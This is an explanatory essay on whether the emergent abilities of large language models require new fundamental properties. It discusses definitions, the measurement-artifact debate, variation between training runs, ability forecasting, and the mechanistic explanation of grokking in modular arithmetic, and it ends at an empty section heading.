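# Do the emergent abilities of large language models require new fundamental properties or a reductive explanation?

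## What does it mean to call a language model's ability emergent?

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, have repeatedly gained abilities that smaller models of the same design hardly showed. Machine learning researchers call such abilities emergent. Philosophers have used the word since the 1870s, some of them in a much stronger sense, for a feature of a whole that nobody could derive from its parts, even in principle. An ability may well be emergent in the first sense without being emergent in the second.

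The usual example is three-digit addition in GPT-3, a series of eight models that OpenAI presented in 2020 and that differed mainly in size. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, Brown and colleagues (2020) gave each model 2,000 random addition problems, put fifty solved examples before each question, and counted only exactly right answers. The five smallest models got less than 1% right. The sixth, with 6.7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), got about 1%, the seventh, with 13 billion, got 8%, and the largest, with 175 billion, got 80%. Anyone extrapolating from the first six results would have expected the two largest models to score near zero too.

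Some background on how the models work helps explain why this surprised people. A language model takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns a probability to every token that might come next. It writes by choosing a likely token, adding it to the text and repeating the process. The probabilities are computed by a network of simple units arranged in layers. Each unit multiplies its inputs by numbers called weights, adds up the results, applies a fixed function to the sum and passes on the resulting value, called an activation. The weights make up nearly all of the model's parameters. They start out random, and training adjusts them so that the network gives more probability to the token that actually came next. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, distinguish pretraining, which does this on an enormous body of text, from the later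 training that turns the result into a chatbot. The GPT-3 models in the addition test had only gone through pretraining. The fifty examples changed no weights because they were just part of the text that the model had to continue, a method known as few-shot prompting.

The training loss measures how badly the network predicts. For a single token, it is −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the network gave to the correct token, and the overall loss is the average over many tokens. As models grew, the loss fell in a regular pattern, described by a formula called a scaling law. If data and computing power keep pace with the number of parameters *N*, the loss is roughly *a*·*N*^(−*b*), where *a* and *b* are constants that researchers fit to their measurements. Every doubling of *N* then shrinks the loss by the same factor.

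Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues (2022), in *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models*, compared this regularity with the addition scores. The loss was predictable, but accuracy on a particular benchmark, meaning the share of right answers on a fixed set of test questions, often was not. They saw these results as compatible because three-digit addition is a tiny part of everything a model might write. Performance on it can change quickly while the average over all text changes slowly, much as one day's weather is harder to forecast than a seasonal average. The dispute over metrics begins with a finding by Henighan and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling*, that even in arithmetic, the loss on correct answers improved steadily with model size.

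The widely used definition comes from *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), in which Wei, Tay and colleagues call an ability emergent if it is "not present in smaller models but is present in larger ...". They add that such an ability could not have been predicted simply by extrapolating from the smaller models, and that performance typically stays close to random guessing up to some threshold of scale and is well above it afterwards. The idea goes back to the physicist Philip Anderson's 1972 essay "More Is Different". *Emergence* (2025), a review of the concept across the sciences, reports more than 5,500 citations of Wei and colleagues' paper, and *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still uses their definition.

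Wei and colleagues say that three-digit addition emerges in the GPT-3 model with 13 billion parameters, which got 92% of the problems wrong. They set the threshold where accuracy first clearly exceeds chance. It seems sensible to reserve the word "ability" for reliable success on a defined kind of task, and by that definition only the largest GPT-3 model came close to having the ability to add three-digit numbers.

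The threshold also varies between models. On a similar arithmetic benchmark, the performance of Google's LaMDA models rose sharply at 68 billion parameters, compared with 13 billion for GPT-3, and Wei and colleagues warn that better training data could lower such thresholds. Newer models have since needed far fewer parameters. *Modular Arithmetic* (2025) reports scores of 98.5 to 100% on simple addition for models with 7 to 9 billion parameters and no special training in arithmetic. So there is no single model size at which the ability to add appears. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) accordingly defines an ability as something observed in a particular series of models, on a particular distribution of tasks, with a particular metric.

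CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, points out that the one-sentence definition mentions neither suddenness nor unpredictability, although the rest of the paper relies on both. Taken literally, the definition would cover skills that develop gradually, just as professional basketball players have abilities they lacked at age five.

### Other uses of the word

Rogers and Luccioni (2023), in *Position*, found at least four uses of "emergent" in research on language models. One is Wei and colleagues' definition, and another is a stricter version that requires the change to be sharp and unpredictable. Some authors mean that nobody explicitly trained the model for the ability. Others mean nearly the opposite, that the model picked up the ability from its pretraining data, and Rogers and Luccioni remark that "learned" would be an adequate word for this.

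Rogers and Luccioni most strongly question the phrase "not explicitly trained". It could mean that the training data held nothing from which a model could learn the ability, or only that the developers didn't know what the data held. A chatbot's plausible-looking chess moves can be emergent in the second, weaker sense, but they are not very mysterious, since the web is full of chess transcripts. To show that an ability is emergent in the stronger sense, someone would have to show that nothing in the training data could have been the basis for it. Rogers and Luccioni knew of no study that had done this and no adequate method for doing it.

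Addition shows how hard it is to establish that a model was not trained in an ability. Brown and colleagues searched GPT-3's training data for their 2,000 test problems, written with either a plus sign or the word "plus", and found 17. They also noticed that the model often failed to carry a 1, a mistake in calculation rather than recall. These findings are decent evidence that the model had not memorised the answers, but little evidence that it had no training in addition, because people write sums on the web in many ways that a search for exact strings would miss. Millière and Buckner describe a more modest version of the claim, that abilities such as translation or solving mathematical problems arise as by-products of learning to predict text. They add that researchers can often trace such abilities back to the data afterwards.

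"Emergent" also has an older scientific usage, unrelated to how abilities change with model size. Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025), in *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, trace it from Anderson to John Hopfield, who in 1982 described computation as a collective property of many simple neurons. *On the Emergence of Syntax by Means of Local Interaction* (2026) similarly defines emergence as global order that grows out of local interaction. By that standard, CSET observes, everything a trained network can do is emergent, since engineers design only its basic structure and the training algorithm. This includes both GPT-3's addition and whatever the smallest models could do, so the definition cannot distinguish the abilities that appear suddenly.

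Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025), in *Large Language Models and Emergence*, ask for stronger evidence of emergence, namely a small set of summary variables inside the network that predict its behaviour without reference to individual weights. Berti and colleagues adopt this test and conclude that an abrupt curve is neither necessary nor sufficient for emergence.

Havlík (2025), by contrast, holds in *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* that a network's abilities arise from cooperation among simple components "without being reducible to their individual behaviours". Whether this amounts to the philosophers' strong claim depends on what "reducible" means.

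### Properties, laws and the base

A property is any feature a thing can have, such as being heavy or spinning. A law is a general truth about how things with certain properties behave, including in cases no one has observed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Emergent Properties* uses the example of a tornado, which consists of air, dust and debris. These parts, arranged as they are, form the tornado's base. Meteorologists can understand a tornado fairly well without knowing any particle physics. For a language model, the base is the weights, the activations, the wiring and the hardware.

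A higher-level property supervenes on a base when the property cannot differ unless the base also differs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a forged painting that matches the original down to the last particle, and so must also match it in the arrangement of colours. Likewise, two copies of a model with the same weights, hardware, input and random draws cannot differ in whether they add correctly. The hardware must be the same because, as Havlík notes, small rounding differences in a chip's arithmetic can affect how a network behaves. Supervenience means that two things vary together, but it doesn't explain why they do. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Supervenience* describes an old worry that supervenience is only a sign that one thing determines another, not the determining itself.

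A reductive explanation goes further by deriving the higher-level property from the base and its laws, without adding any other basic property or law. For a tornado, it would derive the spinning column from the mechanics of air, heat and moisture.

Chalmers, in *Varieties of Emergence*, warns that "emergence" stands for two different concepts. Weak emergence is novelty at a higher level that is compatible with the lower level and its laws fixing everything. Strong emergence requires that truths about the higher level do not follow from truths about the lower level, even in principle. A tornado would be strongly emergent if its air moved in ways that the laws of air could not explain, even with a complete calculation, so that meteorologists had to add a law that holds only inside tornadoes. Wilson (2024), in *Precis of Metaphysical Emergence*, distinguishes the two by whether they are compatible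 with physicalism, roughly the view that physical facts fix all the others, and holds that only weak emergence is.

Believers in strong emergence usually also accept supervenience. They hold that laws of nature tie the new property to its base, so the same base always comes with the same property. Their view is therefore consistent with identical models behaving identically.

The question is then whether explaining an ability such as three-digit addition requires a primitive property, one that a theory must take as basic because its effects follow from nothing else in the theory, or only a derivation from the base, possibly a very long one. For a single sum, a derivation is enough, since with enough patience one could carry out the network's multiplications and additions by hand and arrive at its answer. But the ability covers a whole range of sums, perhaps in many models with different weights,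 and anyone who argues for a primitive property has to show that this general ability requires one. If the explanation must also cover why training produced such weights in the largest model and not in the smaller ones, the derivation has to include the data and the training procedure.

CSET says in a footnote that strong emergence certainly does not apply to deep learning, but gives no argument. Havlík's formula is harder to classify. No single unit in GPT-3 can add, just as no single air molecule is a whirlwind, but whirlwinds don't require new fundamental properties. GPT-3's ability to add would require them only if all its units and the connections between them could not fully account for it.

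### Four separate claims

People who call an ability emergent may be claiming that it was unpredicted, sudden, untrained or irreducible, and they often shift from one claim to another. Whether an ability was unpredicted depends on the forecasters and their methods, whether it was sudden depends on the shape of the performance curve, and whether it was untrained depends on the training data and objectives. Only the claim that it is irreducible is about how the ability relates to the lower-level properties it depends on.

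A change can be sudden but predictable, like the freezing of water, and the same may be true of some abilities in language models. Wei and colleagues suggest that a task requiring *l* sequential steps might need a network with at least on the order of *l* layers, in which case one could calculate the threshold beforehand. An ability can also grow slowly and still come as a surprise because nobody tested for it. Ganguli and colleagues stress that whole areas of competence may stay unknown until someone happens to type the right input.

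Whether an ability can be predicted also depends on preparation. Rogers and Luccioni note that OpenAI predicted a result for GPT-4 from models with a thousandth of the computing power, but it had chosen the test in advance and worked to make scaling predictable. Wei and colleagues' tests were unplanned, and extrapolation there could fail even across a factor of two. The addition scores also don't show how suddenly GPT-3 improved, because it had no model between 13 and 175 billion parameters, a more than thirteenfold gap.

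An ability that a model was not specifically trained for can improve gradually with size. Brown and colleagues also had the GPT-3 models unscramble words, a task so artificial that the pretraining text is unlikely to contain it, and performance on most versions rose fairly smoothly with size. An ability can also appear suddenly even when models are trained for it. Wei and colleagues' list includes eight-digit addition with a "scratchpad", on which the model writes out intermediate steps. Researchers had trained models to do exactly this, and the scratchpad still helped only those with 40 million parameters or more. Developers can also expect an ability that they did nothing special to instil. After the 2020 results, for example, they could reasonably have expected a larger successor to be better at addition.

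Irreducibility needs a separate argument, because an ability can be sudden and hard to predict in practice and still depend on an identifiable part of the underlying network. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) describes abilities that appear abruptly during training, at a moment that varies with the random starting weights. Each appears together with at least one attention pattern, which governs how much the network draws on each of the other tokens in the text. When the researchers copied learned patterns into an earlier version of a model, the ability could appear there too.

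A strongly emergent property also need not be unpredictable, sudden or unintended. C. D. Broad, who gave the classic account of strong emergence in 1925, held that nobody could deduce an emergent property of a whole from complete knowledge of its parts in isolation or in other arrangements. He also held that the same parts in the same arrangement always have that property, so anyone who has observed the combination once can predict the property every time. His account also allows the property to develop gradually, or an engineer to train for it on purpose.

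## Are the sudden jumps real or produced by the measurement?

A test score can jump while the model improves steadily, because many tests give no credit for an answer that is nearly right. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) argue in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that this explains most of the reported jumps. They question the two features that made Wei and colleagues' examples striking: performance rose sharply, and nobody had predicted the model size at which it would.

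Their argument starts from the scaling law for the loss. If the loss per token is *a*·*N*^(−*b*), and the loss is −log *p*, then the probability of the right token is *p* = exp(−*a*·*N*^(−*b*)), which climbs gradually towards 1 as the number of parameters *N* grows. Now take a task whose answer is *L* tokens long, and count the answer as right only if every token is right. If mistakes on different tokens are independent, the chance of a right answer is *p* multiplied by itself *L* times, or *p*^*L*. A more lenient score would count the wrong tokens, of which there are *L*(1 − *p*) on average. For an answer of ten tokens, the two scores behave very differently:

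| Chance of getting one token right | Chance of getting all ten right | Average number of wrong tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.001 | 5 |
| 0.8 | 0.11 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 0.35 | 1 |
| 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.1 |

By the time the model gets 11% of whole answers right, its number of wrong tokens has already fallen from five to two, so someone looking only at whole answers would have missed most of the progress.

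Schaeffer and colleagues concede that the independence assumption is false, because a model that fails to carry a 1 may get several digits wrong at once. They use the formula as an approximation. The exact scaling law doesn't matter much, since any smooth rise in *p* gives a similar result.

Too little data can make the curve look even sharper. A model that gets each token right half the time will produce about one perfect ten-token answer in a thousand, so it will most likely score zero on a test with 100 questions. And if there are few large models to test, the steep part of the curve falls between two data points.

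A rough calculation for GPT-3's three-digit addition shows how much of the jump exact-match scoring could explain. If we treat each answer as three independent digits, the three largest models' scores of 1%, 8% and 80% correspond to success rates per digit of about 22%, 43% and 93%. The last step then more than doubles the success rate instead of multiplying it by ten. On this assumption, exact-match scoring exaggerated a big improvement that would have been visible in the per-digit rates too.

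### Tests on arithmetic, BIG-bench and vision models

Schaeffer and colleagues tested their explanation on four GPT-3 models that OpenAI let outsiders query, ranging from 350 million to 175 billion parameters. They had the models multiply two-digit numbers and add four-digit numbers, with two solved examples in each prompt. When the answer had four or five digits, exact-match accuracy rose sharply at the largest size. When they rescored the same outputs by token edit distance, the number of tokens one must insert, delete or replace to reach the right answer, the improvement looked gradual. With more test questions, they found that even the smallest model got whole answers right more often than chance. Accuracy also fell roughly geometrically as answers got longer, as *p*^*L* predicts. This last result is the strongest evidence because it tests the formula directly.

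Berti and colleagues are not persuaded, noting that Schaeffer and colleagues give no error bounds or statistical tests for the match between formula and data. They also object that the graphs with extra test data have a logarithmic vertical axis, which makes a rise from under 10% to nearly 100% look modest.

The second test used BIG-bench, a collection of 204 tasks. Nautilus' *How Quickly Do Large Language Models Learn Unexpected Skills?* (2024) reports that 450 researchers put it together. Schaeffer and colleagues reason that if an ability really appears suddenly, the jump should show up under every reasonable metric. They found possible jumps under at most 5 of the benchmark's 39 preferred metrics. Exact match and multiple-choice grade accounted for more than 92% of the cases in a list of emergent abilities that Wei had compiled by hand. Multiple-choice grade is 1 if the model gives the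 right option the highest probability and 0 otherwise, however close the probabilities are.

The 92% figure is hard to interpret without knowing how common these two metrics are across the tasks. If most tasks use one of them, most of the jumps will appear there whatever their cause. The count of five metrics also depends on a strict threshold. Schaeffer and colleagues measured suddenness by dividing the gap between a model family's best and worst scores by the typical step from one model to the next and, according to Berti and colleagues, required a ratio above 100. Four models scoring 5%, 10%, 20% and 90% would have a ratio of only 8.5.

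Schaeffer and colleagues ran a more direct check on Google's LaMDA models, whose outputs on BIG-bench are public. On some tasks, LaMDA's performance jumped under the multiple-choice grade. The jumps disappeared when they rescored those tasks with the Brier score, which adds up the squared differences between the model's probabilities and the correct answers.

Finally, Schaeffer and colleagues deliberately produced jumps in image models, where nobody had reported any. They trained small networks to compress and reconstruct photographs, and the average error fell smoothly as the networks grew. When they instead counted only the images whose error was below a fixed cutoff, the ability to reconstruct images seemed to appear suddenly in the same networks. Networks that classify handwritten characters gave a similar result when they scored a point only for getting a whole set of images right. These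 experiments prove that a metric can create a jump, but not that this happened in any particular language model. Schaeffer and colleagues say they don't claim that language models cannot have emergent abilities.

### Does partial credit measure the right thing?

One reply is that people who ask for a sum want the entire answer to be correct. Berti and colleagues give the example of a model that answers 2724 to 4237 + 5487, when the correct answer is 9724. The answer has only one wrong token, so it scores as nearly right under token edit distance, but it is off by 7,000. Quanta Magazine also reports that other scientists thought the work attributing the jumps to measurement did not fully dispel the idea of emergence.

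This reply seems right. If an ability is reliable success on a kind of task, exact match measures the ability, and edit distance measures something else that helps to explain it. But the reply doesn't refute the *p*^*L* argument, and arguably makes it more interesting. The sharp rise in fully correct answers is then a real fact about the models that follows arithmetically from a gradual rise in success on single tokens. That is a small-scale reductive explanation, although it doesn't explain why a larger model's weights give the right token a higher probability.

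Another reply is that thresholds appear even with continuous metrics. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on up to three trillion tokens, saved copies during training, and tested each copy on twelve benchmarks. They plotted the scores against training loss instead of model size. On each benchmark, the scores of all three sizes fell on the same curve. On eight benchmarks, the scores improved from the start. On the other four, they stayed at the level of random guessing until the loss had dropped to about 2.2, which corresponds to a typical probability of 11% for the correct token, and then began to rise. These four were MMLU and C-Eval, which are multiple-choice exams in English and Chinese, and GSM8K, a set of school-level maths word problems, in the original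 and in translation.

On MMLU the answer is a single letter, so errors cannot multiply over a long string of tokens. All-or-nothing grading could still hide progress, so Du and colleagues also tracked the probability that the model gave to the correct option on MMLU and C-Eval. That probability also began to rise only once the loss fell below a threshold.

The Brier score did improve earlier, but Du and colleagues argue that this was not progress on the task. A model that answers A with full confidence to every four-option question gets a Brier score of 1.5, while one that always gives each option 25% gets 0.75, where lower is better. Neither has learned anything about the questions, so only scores below 0.75 count as evidence of ability. Du and colleagues suspect that LaMDA's scores also improved without such learning. They infer from the low values that Schaeffer and colleagues divided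 the Brier score by the number of options. If so, only the largest LaMDA model beat random guessing on the four tasks in question, and the smooth curve would mostly show the smaller models becoming less confident in their guesses.

This is a good objection to one of the mirage paper's tests, but it doesn't apply to the arithmetic results. Du and colleagues didn't find a sudden jump either. Their scores stay flat up to a threshold and then climb gradually. Performance may be changing even where the scores are flat. *U-Shaped and Inverted-U Scaling Behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* sorts questions by difficulty and finds that, as models grow, performance on hard questions gets worse and then better, while performance on easy questions gets better, then worse, then steadily better. These trends cancel out for a while, and the average rises sharply once performance on the easy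 questions starts improving again.

Researchers also dispute how far loss determines ability. Berti and colleagues describe work by Elhady and colleagues, who continued training a Llama 2 model on new languages, with and without some English in the training data. The two versions predicted text in the new language almost equally well but differed by up to seven points on benchmarks. Berti and colleagues say this directly contradicts Du and colleagues. It looks more like a limit on Du and colleagues' result, since they claimed only that equal loss means equal ability when models are trained on the same data, and these two versions were trained on different data.

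### Are the abilities just in-context learning?

Lu and colleagues raised a different doubt in 2023. They suspected that mainly one ability had emerged, in-context learning (picking up a task from examples in the prompt), rather than many separate ones. According to Berti and colleagues, Lu and colleagues tested models from four families (GPT-3, T5, LLaMA and Falcon) on 22 tasks and separated the effect of examples in the prompt from that of instruction tuning, which is later training on following instructions. Without examples, the models did only slightly better than random guessing on all but two tasks. The exceptions were a task on Hindu mythology, which relies on memory, and one on the grammar of nonsense words, which tests knowledge of language. Lu and colleagues concluded that in-context learning, together with memory and linguistic knowledge, accounts for the supposed emergent abilities,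 and that instruction tuning does not produce genuine reasoning.

If this is right, there are fewer things to explain, but explaining them isn't much easier. The solved sums in GPT-3's addition test showed what the task was, but the network still had to compute the next answer. Smaller models failed even with examples in the same format. So either in-context learning improves a great deal with size, which needs explaining just as much, or larger models can also do something with the numbers that smaller ones can't.

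Berti and colleagues doubt that Lu and colleagues' finding applies to newer models, and cite Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score of 96.4% on GSM8K. High scores make it hard to maintain that a model needs solved examples in the test prompt, but they don't refute Lu and colleagues on their own, since such models have had a lot of additional training in following instructions and solving problems.

### Variation between training runs

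Nearly all the curves in this debate come from one training run per model size, but training involves chance. A number called the seed sets the random starting weights and the order of the training data, so a different seed gives a different model. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) asked in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* what the curves would look like with hundreds of seeds.

Researchers trained small language models to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40-digit numbers, using 200 random seeds at each model size. At many sizes, the runs either learned to handle the longer sums or largely failed, with few in between. As the models grew, the share of successful runs rose gradually, but the most common result switched abruptly from failure to success. Someone with a single run at each size could therefore get a steep curve or an almost straight one, depending on luck.

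Zhao and colleagues checked whether exact-match scoring had created the two groups by replacing it with a continuous measure, the loss on the worst token in each answer. The two groups remained. This counts against the simplest version of the mirage argument, in which every model lies somewhere on one smooth curve and only the scoring splits them into successes and failures.

To get closer to real language models, they took a version of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 with half a billion parameters, scrambled its last attention layer and its output layer, and trained it further with 80 random seeds on a mixture of news text and MMLU-style questions. When questions made up 10% of the mixture, some runs ended near 0% on MMLU and the rest at 25% or more. The loss also fell into more than one cluster, which was very unlikely to be chance according to a statistical test. Every run of a version three times larger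 scored about 25% or more. Guessing gives 25%, and the runs near 0% had failed to learn to answer with one of the four letters, so the divide largely reflects whether a run learned the answer format rather than a broader ability.

On this view, a jump in a single run is real, and its probability changes smoothly with model size. The addition experiments still show one sharp threshold. No run succeeded with fewer than three layers or with only one attention head per layer, and a group of highly successful runs appeared abruptly at that threshold. Most runs did not succeed until the models were much larger, so an ability can become possible at a much smaller size than the one at which a typical curve starts to rise sharply.

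Nobody can afford to train hundreds of copies of a very large model, and the evidence from medium-sized ones on how much results vary between runs is mixed. *Physics of Language Models* (2025) reports large differences in benchmark accuracy among eight runs of models with 1.3 billion parameters. The differences remained large when the data order was fixed and only the starting weights varied. In *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026), three runs of a model with 3 billion parameters averaged 54.3, 54.0 and 54.5 across a set of benchmarks. These results are compatible, because an average over many tasks can stay stable while scores on single tasks vary. However, three runs are too few to rule out rare failures.

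The clearest evidence for abrupt change comes from following models through training, not from comparing models of different sizes. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* follows ten training runs with different random seeds at each of five sizes of Pythia, a family of open models, from 14 to 410 million parameters. One task was to continue a repeated sequence of numbers, scored only on the next token. The probability of the right token, *p*, stayed very small for a long time and then rose sharply between one saved copy of the model and the next. All ten runs learned the task at each of the two largest sizes, but some of the smaller models never did. Larger models also learned it earlier on average. Schaeffer and colleagues assumed that *p* rises smoothly. That assumption can fail for a single skill in a single model, but it could still hold for averages,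 since many small jumps at different times add up to a smooth curve.

Even a jump in *p* can be predictable. Induction heads are components that continue a pattern from earlier in the text, and they form abruptly during training. *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* (2025) fits a formula that uses the amount of text in each training step to calculate when this happens, and the formula fits well across three seeds.

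### How well can researchers forecast abilities?

Forecasts of abilities have improved since 2022, but unevenly. In *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024), Schaeffer and his co-authors examine why scores on particular tasks remain much harder to predict than the loss. According to Berti and colleagues' summary of the paper, one difficulty is that a multiple-choice score depends on the probabilities of the wrong options as well as the right one. A larger model can give the right answer a higher probability than a smaller model did and still get the question wrong, because it gives a wrong answer an even higher probability.

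Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found that only 18 of them, or 39%, improved smoothly and predictably as the loss fell. On the rest, scores jumped suddenly, got worse, went up and down, were very noisy or showed no trend. Small differences in setup also mattered. Scores on one benchmark of common-sense questions followed a clean trend in one study and rose and fell in another, even though the models in both were trained on the same collection of web text. So scores can be hard to predict for reasons that have nothing to do with emergence.

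Accuracy is easier to predict under controlled conditions. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) cites work in which accuracy followed simple power laws in training compute, as long as the models were trained in the same way. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) trains a neural network to forecast a model's accuracy and reports an average error of 1.99 percentage points on 66 tasks, against 3.56 for a standard S-shaped curve. The network uses the model's earlier accuracy as input, so this is easier than predicting an ability that no model has yet shown.

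Emergent abilities got their name from tasks on which every small model scores about zero. These tasks are the hard case because there is no trend to extend. *Hinted Scaling Laws* (van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues, 2026) makes them easier in small steps. It adds to each prompt either the first part of a worked solution, such as 30% of it, or the whole solution with half of the words hidden. In another version, a stronger model that has seen the solution influences the choice of each token. With enough help, even weak models get some answers right, and their scores rise smoothly with both more help and more training compute. The paper fits one formula to both trends and uses it to calculate the score of a larger model with no help.

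They tried this on GSM8K, a benchmark on which Du and colleagues had found a threshold. The models in their main series scored close to zero until training reached about 10^22 arithmetic operations. Using only models trained with at most 10^20 operations, they predicted the score of a model trained with 10^23, a thousand times more, to within 3 percentage points of the actual 25.9%. A standard scaling law fitted to the same models was off by 13 points. Across several model families and three benchmarks, hints reduced the median prediction error from 21 points to 4.3.

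These forecasts were of results that already existed. The method needs worked solutions and cannot predict an ability that nobody has thought to test. But it does show that a flat line at zero may reflect a test that is too hard to detect differences between small models, and that the information needed for a forecast was already available.

In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) summarize the state of the field as showing that well-chosen metrics reduce the irregularity but do not eliminate it. That seems fair. All-or-nothing scoring made many of the early jumps look sharper than they were, and few people now defend the original curves. Abrupt changes also occur under continuous measures, but the best evidence for them comes from small models and from changes during training. For the largest models, it is unclear how much of a given jump is due to scoring, chance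 variation between runs, or a real threshold.

### What a jump can and cannot prove

Whether the jumps are real matters less than one might expect to the question of new fundamental properties. Water flows just above 0 °C and is rigid just below it. It also expands by about 9% when it freezes, whichever instrument is used to measure it. Although this jump is real, physicists explain ice by how the same molecules, under the same forces, settle into a lattice, without adding a fundamental property that takes effect at the freezing point.

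A smooth curve also doesn't prove that an ability requires no new fundamental properties. Suppose water molecules in large groups attracted each other with an additional force that grew slightly with each added molecule and didn't follow from any law about smaller groups. Drops would get slightly stiffer as they got bigger, with no jump at any size, but physics would still need a new basic law to account for the force.

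Schaeffer told Stanford's institute for human-centred AI that there is no evidence in language models that "the whole is greater than the sum of its parts". He may well be right, but his graphs can't establish this, because they show only how quickly performance changes between models of different sizes, each with its own weights. To find out whether the weights and activations of any one model fully account for what it can do, researchers have to examine the inside of that model.

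## How far have sudden abilities been explained by mechanisms inside the model?

Researchers who look inside a model can explain a sudden ability in three ways. They can show which components of the finished model compute the answer and by what steps. They can explain why the ability appeared when it did, rather than earlier or more gradually. And they can predict the ability before any model has it. Success at one of these doesn't guarantee success at the others. Seismologists, for example, know how earthquakes work and why stress builds up along a fault, but they can't predict the day the fault will slip.

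Whether an ability requires a new fundamental property depends mostly on how the ability works. If someone can derive a model's right answers from its weights, no further property is needed to explain them. A failure to predict the ability matters less, since earthquakes are also hard to predict and nobody thinks they require a new fundamental property.

### Grokking

The best-understood sudden ability is modular arithmetic in very small networks. In modular addition, counting starts again at 0 when the total reaches a fixed number, called the modulus. On a 12-hour clock, for example, 9 + 5 is 2.

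Power, Burda and colleagues (2022), in *Grokking*, trained a transformer with about 400,000 parameters on tables of such operations. Transformers are the type of network behind nearly all current language models. Their attention layers move information between tokens, and their other layers process each token separately. The researchers represented each number as an arbitrary symbol, so the network had no information about size or order. In the most dramatic case, they trained it on half of the table for division modulo 97 and tested it on the other half. It got nearly all the training examples right within 1,000 training steps. On the unseen half, it barely improved until step 100,000 and needed close to a million steps to get nearly everything right. Power and colleagues called this delayed success grokking.

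The delay depended on how much of the table the network was trained on. When that share was large, performance on seen and unseen examples improved more or less together. With little data, the delay grew fast. On a task about combining permutations of five objects, removing one more percent of the data increased the median time to generalise by 40 to 50%. The network never generalised on some operations, such as *x*³ + *xy*² + *y*, within the available training time, even when trained on 95% of the table. Weight decay, which shrinks all the weights slightly at each step, more than halved the amount of data needed to generalise on the permutation task.

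Power and colleagues also plotted the output weights of a network that had learned modular addition and found the numbers arranged in a circle. They didn't work out how the network used the circle.

### How the network adds

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer on 30% of the 12,769 possible sums modulo 113. The model soon got all the training sums right, and after about 10,000 passes through the data it could do the others too. The researchers then reconstructed its method from the weights.

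In a simpler example, with a modulus of 7, the numbers 0 to 6 sit at equal distances around a circle, so each step is a turn of about 51°. Adding 5 and 4 means turning five steps from 0 and then four more. Nine steps are one full circle plus two, so the answer is 2.

The network does this with coordinates. Its first layer represents each number *a* by cos(*wa*) and sin(*wa*), where *w* = 2π*k*/*P*, *P* is the modulus, and the whole number *k*, the frequency, sets how far around the circle each step goes. The middle of the network then combines the two inputs according to two identities from school trigonometry:

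cos(*w*(*a* + *b*)) = cos(*wa*)cos(*wb*) − sin(*wa*)sin(*wb*)

sin(*w*(*a* + *b*)) = sin(*wa*)cos(*wb*) + cos(*wa*)sin(*wb*)

For 5 + 4 modulo 7 with *k* = 1, the first line is (−0.22)(−0.90) − (−0.97)(−0.43), or −0.22, which is the cosine for the number 2. Finally, the output weights give every candidate answer *c* a score of cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*)). The score is 1 for the right answer and lower for all the others. The network adds up the scores from several frequencies and picks the highest total. With two frequencies, the scores for 5 + 4 modulo 7 look like this:

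| Candidate answer | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score with *k* = 1 | −0.22 | 0.62 | 1 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.90 |
| Score with *k* = 2 | −0.90 | −0.22 | 1 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| Total | −1.12 | 0.40 | 2 | 0.40 | −1.12 | −0.28 | −0.28 |

Each frequency has different wrong answers that score almost as well as the right one, and only the right answer scores well on both. Using more than one frequency matters more when the modulus is large. With modulus 113 and a single frequency, the best wrong answer would score 0.998. Nanda and colleagues' network used five frequencies, with *k* equal to 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.

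The researchers' best evidence comes from replacing or removing parts of the network. For 433 of the 512 units in the middle layer, a simple formula with a single frequency explained over 85% of the variation in the unit's activation. When the researchers replaced those units with the formulas, the loss rose by 3% and accuracy stayed the same. Keeping only the five frequencies in the output reduced the loss by 70%. Removing the ten directions in the middle layer that carry the sines and cosines made the network perform worse than random guessing.

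This is very close to a full reductive explanation of how the ability works. The trigonometric identities hold for all numbers, so they explain why the network also correctly computes sums that were not in its training data. The formulas fit 79 units less well, but the network works better when everything outside the five frequencies is removed, so what the formulas leave unexplained looks like noise rather than a hidden source of the ability.

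Modular multiplication took longer to explain. Earlier work had found that networks seemed to use all frequencies for it, which suggested a different and much messier method. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) attributes the apparent mess to the mathematical tool used in the analysis. Modulo 7, every number from 1 to 6 is a power of 3. For example, 2 is 3² and 6 is 3³, so 2 × 6 is 3⁵, which is 5. Multiplying the numbers therefore amounts to adding these exponents, which are called discrete logarithms. The network turns multiplication into addition in this way, and again uses only a few frequencies when it is analyzed in terms of the exponents. Power and colleagues had already noted that the two operations are indistinguishable to a network that receives only arbitrary symbols. A mechanism that looks very complicated may therefore just need a better description, although this worked because mathematicians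 already knew the right one.

*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) describes earlier work in which different training settings led networks to learn different circuits for modular addition.

### Why the jump comes late

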